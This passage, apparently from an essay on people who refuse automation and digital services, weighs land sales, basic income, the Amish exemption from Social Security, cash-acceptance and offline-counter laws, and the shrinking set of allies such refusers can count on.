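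The household could also sell some of its land. Five acres would now fetch $400,000, and an annual return of just over 7 per cent on that would cover the whole shortfall, even at the high rate of tax. That income would come from the machines the household refuses to use. Its children would find it harder to live the same way, since a farm like their parents' would cost $2.5 million. A family that rents would have no land to sell and would probably face a much higher rent.

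A basic income of $15,000 a person would bring the household $90,000 a year and solve the problem, as long as the money could arrive by cheque or in cash. But some refusers would object to taking it. The Amish who opted out of Social Security gave up pensions on principle, and they might turn down a basic income for the same reason. They would then depend on church funds, and the church members who pay into those funds would all be losing customers at the same time.

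### Where law is enough

The law can best protect freedoms that only require others to leave refusers alone or to keep a fairly cheap service running. A court can check whether an office has closed its counter, a shop refuses cash or a bank has penalised a customer for not having a digital wallet. These protections could survive automation if courts stay independent and legislators close gaps such as Norway's exemption of unstaffed shops from the duty to take cash.

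Other freedoms also need money. Patients can use a right to see a human doctor only if they can afford one or the state pays. People who make chairs by hand need customers who want them, which no law can guarantee. Refusers who want to live together need land, and they have to own it before prices rise or have a government reserve it for them. Even legal title protects them only while powerful neighbours respect it, as the history of Native Americans shows.

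Exemptions from general rules depend most on whether outsiders tolerate them. The Amish make up roughly one American in 850, they look after their own members, and many other Americans like them. Congress could exempt them from Social Security at almost no cost. It would be much less willing to exempt a tenth of the population, and the reasoning in *United States v. Lee* suggests that the courts would not require it to.

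Offline counters are easier to defend when many people use them. For now, people who refuse digital services have allies among the old, the disabled and people who are bad with computers. As the generations who grew up without the internet die out, fewer people will need offline counters, and a larger share of those who still use them will be people who could use the technology but choose not to. They may also lose some of their strongest defenders. Two of the organisations that took the Brussels law to court were trade union federations, which would have far fewer members if machines did most of the work.
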